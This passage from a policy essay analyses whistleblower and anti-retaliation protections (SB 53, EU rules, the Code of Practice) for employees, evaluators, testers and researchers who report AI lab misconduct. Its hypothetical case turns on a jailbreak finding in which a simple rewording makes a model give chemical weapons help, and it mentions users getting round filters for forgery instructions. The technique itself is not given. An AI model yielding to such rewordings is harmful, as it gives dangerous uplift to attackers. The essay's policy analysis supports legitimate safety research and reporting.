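| **SEC Rule 21F-17** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible securities violations, to the commission only |

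The rule in the last row protects less than it appears to. It only keeps a reporting channel open and doesn't restore anyone's job, login or account.

### One finding, four people who report it

Suppose a lab in California says publicly that its newest model refuses 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons. The lab keeps repeating this claim after seeing test results in which a simple change to the request gets expert-level help in 22 of 100 attempts. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this is probably one. Four people separately discover the problem and report it confidentially to the state attorney general on 1 June. By 10 June the lab has found out about all four and retaliated against them.

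**The employee** works on the lab's risk team, so SB 53 protects her if the lab fires her for her report. She can ask a judge for a temporary order within days. Once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the lab has to prove that it would have fired her anyway. A colleague in marketing who made the same report would have to rely on section 1102.5, which should also cover her because she reported a violation of law.

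Suppose a lab revokes an embedded evaluator's logins and ends her organisation's placement. Her salary continues, so she has no lost wages to claim. SB 53 probably doesn't apply, and the federal bill wouldn't either unless the lab paid her personally. Her best protection is her organisation's contract with the lab, if it covers retaliation. She would have a much better case if the lab and the placement were in Germany, because the EU directive treats cancelling a service contract as a possible reprisal.

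**The invited tester** signed a non-disclosure agreement and receives no pay. The lab removes her from its programme and threatens to sue her. The trade secret exception should defeat any trade secret claim, because she told a state official in confidence about a suspected violation. The lab could still sue her for breach of contract. A judge would probably be reluctant to punish someone for reporting lawbreaking to the attorney general, but she would have to pay a lawyer to defend the case. SB 53 does not require the lab to let her back into the programme.

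**The unaffiliated researcher** is a student, and the lab closes her account. No whistleblower law in the table requires the lab to restore it. If the lab also sued her, she could use California's anti-SLAPP law, but that law doesn't cover account suspensions.

The student has one advantage over the employee because she signed no confidentiality agreement and can publish her success rate right away. If the employee gave the same number to a newspaper, SB 53 would not protect her.

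If the lab had made no public claim, the employee could still report the danger itself, because chemical weapons are on SB 53's list. If the model had instead helped with forged prescriptions, she would probably have nothing to report under SB 53 unless the lab had broken another of the Act's rules.

### Labs' own whistleblowing policies

The quickest way to cover contractors would be for labs to promise more than the law requires. SB 53 already makes large labs run an anonymous internal reporting process, but only for covered employees, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. Labs could open the same process to evaluators and invited testers at very little cost.

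Labs' published promises have mostly covered staff. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It didn't extend that promise to contractors or outside testers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit whose founder is one of Gitau's co-authors, is campaigning for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies in full.

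The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has wider language. Labs can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. The code lists several indicators of a healthy risk culture. One example is that a lab does not retaliate against "any person" who acquires information about systemic risks through work for the lab and gives it to the authorities. That covers contractors and probably embedded evaluators, but an example in a list of indicators is much weaker than a right to sue.

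Labs should also say that answering an approved evaluator's questions counts as an internal report. The EU directive lets a company have an outside organisation run its reporting channel, so a lab could appoint the evaluator to that role. American law is less favourable to this arrangement, but a lab that had put the policy in writing would find it hard to punish an employee for talking to the evaluator. It could still discipline someone who handed over material unrelated to the evaluator's questions.

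### Whether to extend these laws to outsiders

Sayidali and colleagues argue that public safety should not depend on whether a lab is paying the tester. They criticize the federal bills for leaving red-teamers and unpaid academics unprotected. The three writers have all campaigned for stronger laws, but the gap they describe is plain from the bills' text.

A lab could reply that suspending a customer is not an employment reprisal, and that treating it as one would produce silly results. If the student loses a $20-a-month account for six months, her loss is $120. Doubling that, as the federal bill does with back pay, gives her $240, which is too little for any lab to notice. The loss that matters to her, half a year of research, is very hard to value.

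The same reply gets stronger if the law makes retaliation easier to prove. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of their report, as California already does for employees. That works well in a company with a few thousand staff. But on a service with hundreds of millions of users, anyone who expected a ban could first send a regulator a two-line complaint and gain 90 days of legal protection, and fraudsters would quickly learn to do this.

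Restoring an account is also riskier than reinstating an employee. A lab can give a reinstated employee harmless work until the case ends, but if a court restores an account along with permission to ignore the filters, the owner can immediately resume collecting forgery instructions.

These objections seem right to me, but only about remedies for customers. Labs choose evaluators and invited testers by name and have written agreements with them, so nobody could gain protection just by opening an account. A lab might have a few hundred such people at a time. The EU directive has covered self-employed people and contractors' staff for years. Congress should adopt the proposal to cover anyone with written permission to access a non-public system, and should list cancelling that access as a form of retaliation.

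For these testers, the most useful remedy would be a quick order restoring access until the end of the agreed term. Compensation matters less, but it should cover the evaluator's organisation as well as the individual. California's new laws could help settle who qualifies. Lau and colleagues report that the state is creating a system to certify independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors. A certificate would be good evidence that someone is a genuine tester, but the law should not require one for protection, because that would exclude newcomers and small groups.

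Ordinary account holders need a separate rule, probably in AI or consumer law. It could give anyone with evidence of research from before the suspension a legal right to the independent appeal that Longpre and colleagues proposed, with a decision in, say, ten days instead of 30. The reviewer could restore normal use, with the usual filters, and make the lab return the researcher's saved work.

The Code of Practice already has a version of this idea. Labs that sign it agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing or publishing. Closing an account would naturally count as "technical" retaliation. In return, evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the 2024 safe harbor proposal. The protection covers only people the lab has admitted under its own published criteria, so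 the student would have to apply first. Still, major labs have accepted that retaliation against an outsider can take forms other than dismissal.

A rule for account holders would also need a penalty that doesn't depend on the researcher's losses. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation of the federal bill. For a lab with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $200 million. That is far too much for one wrongly closed account but reasonable for a policy of closing critics' accounts. A regulator could start with a few thousand dollars for a single case and raise the fine if the lab did it again.
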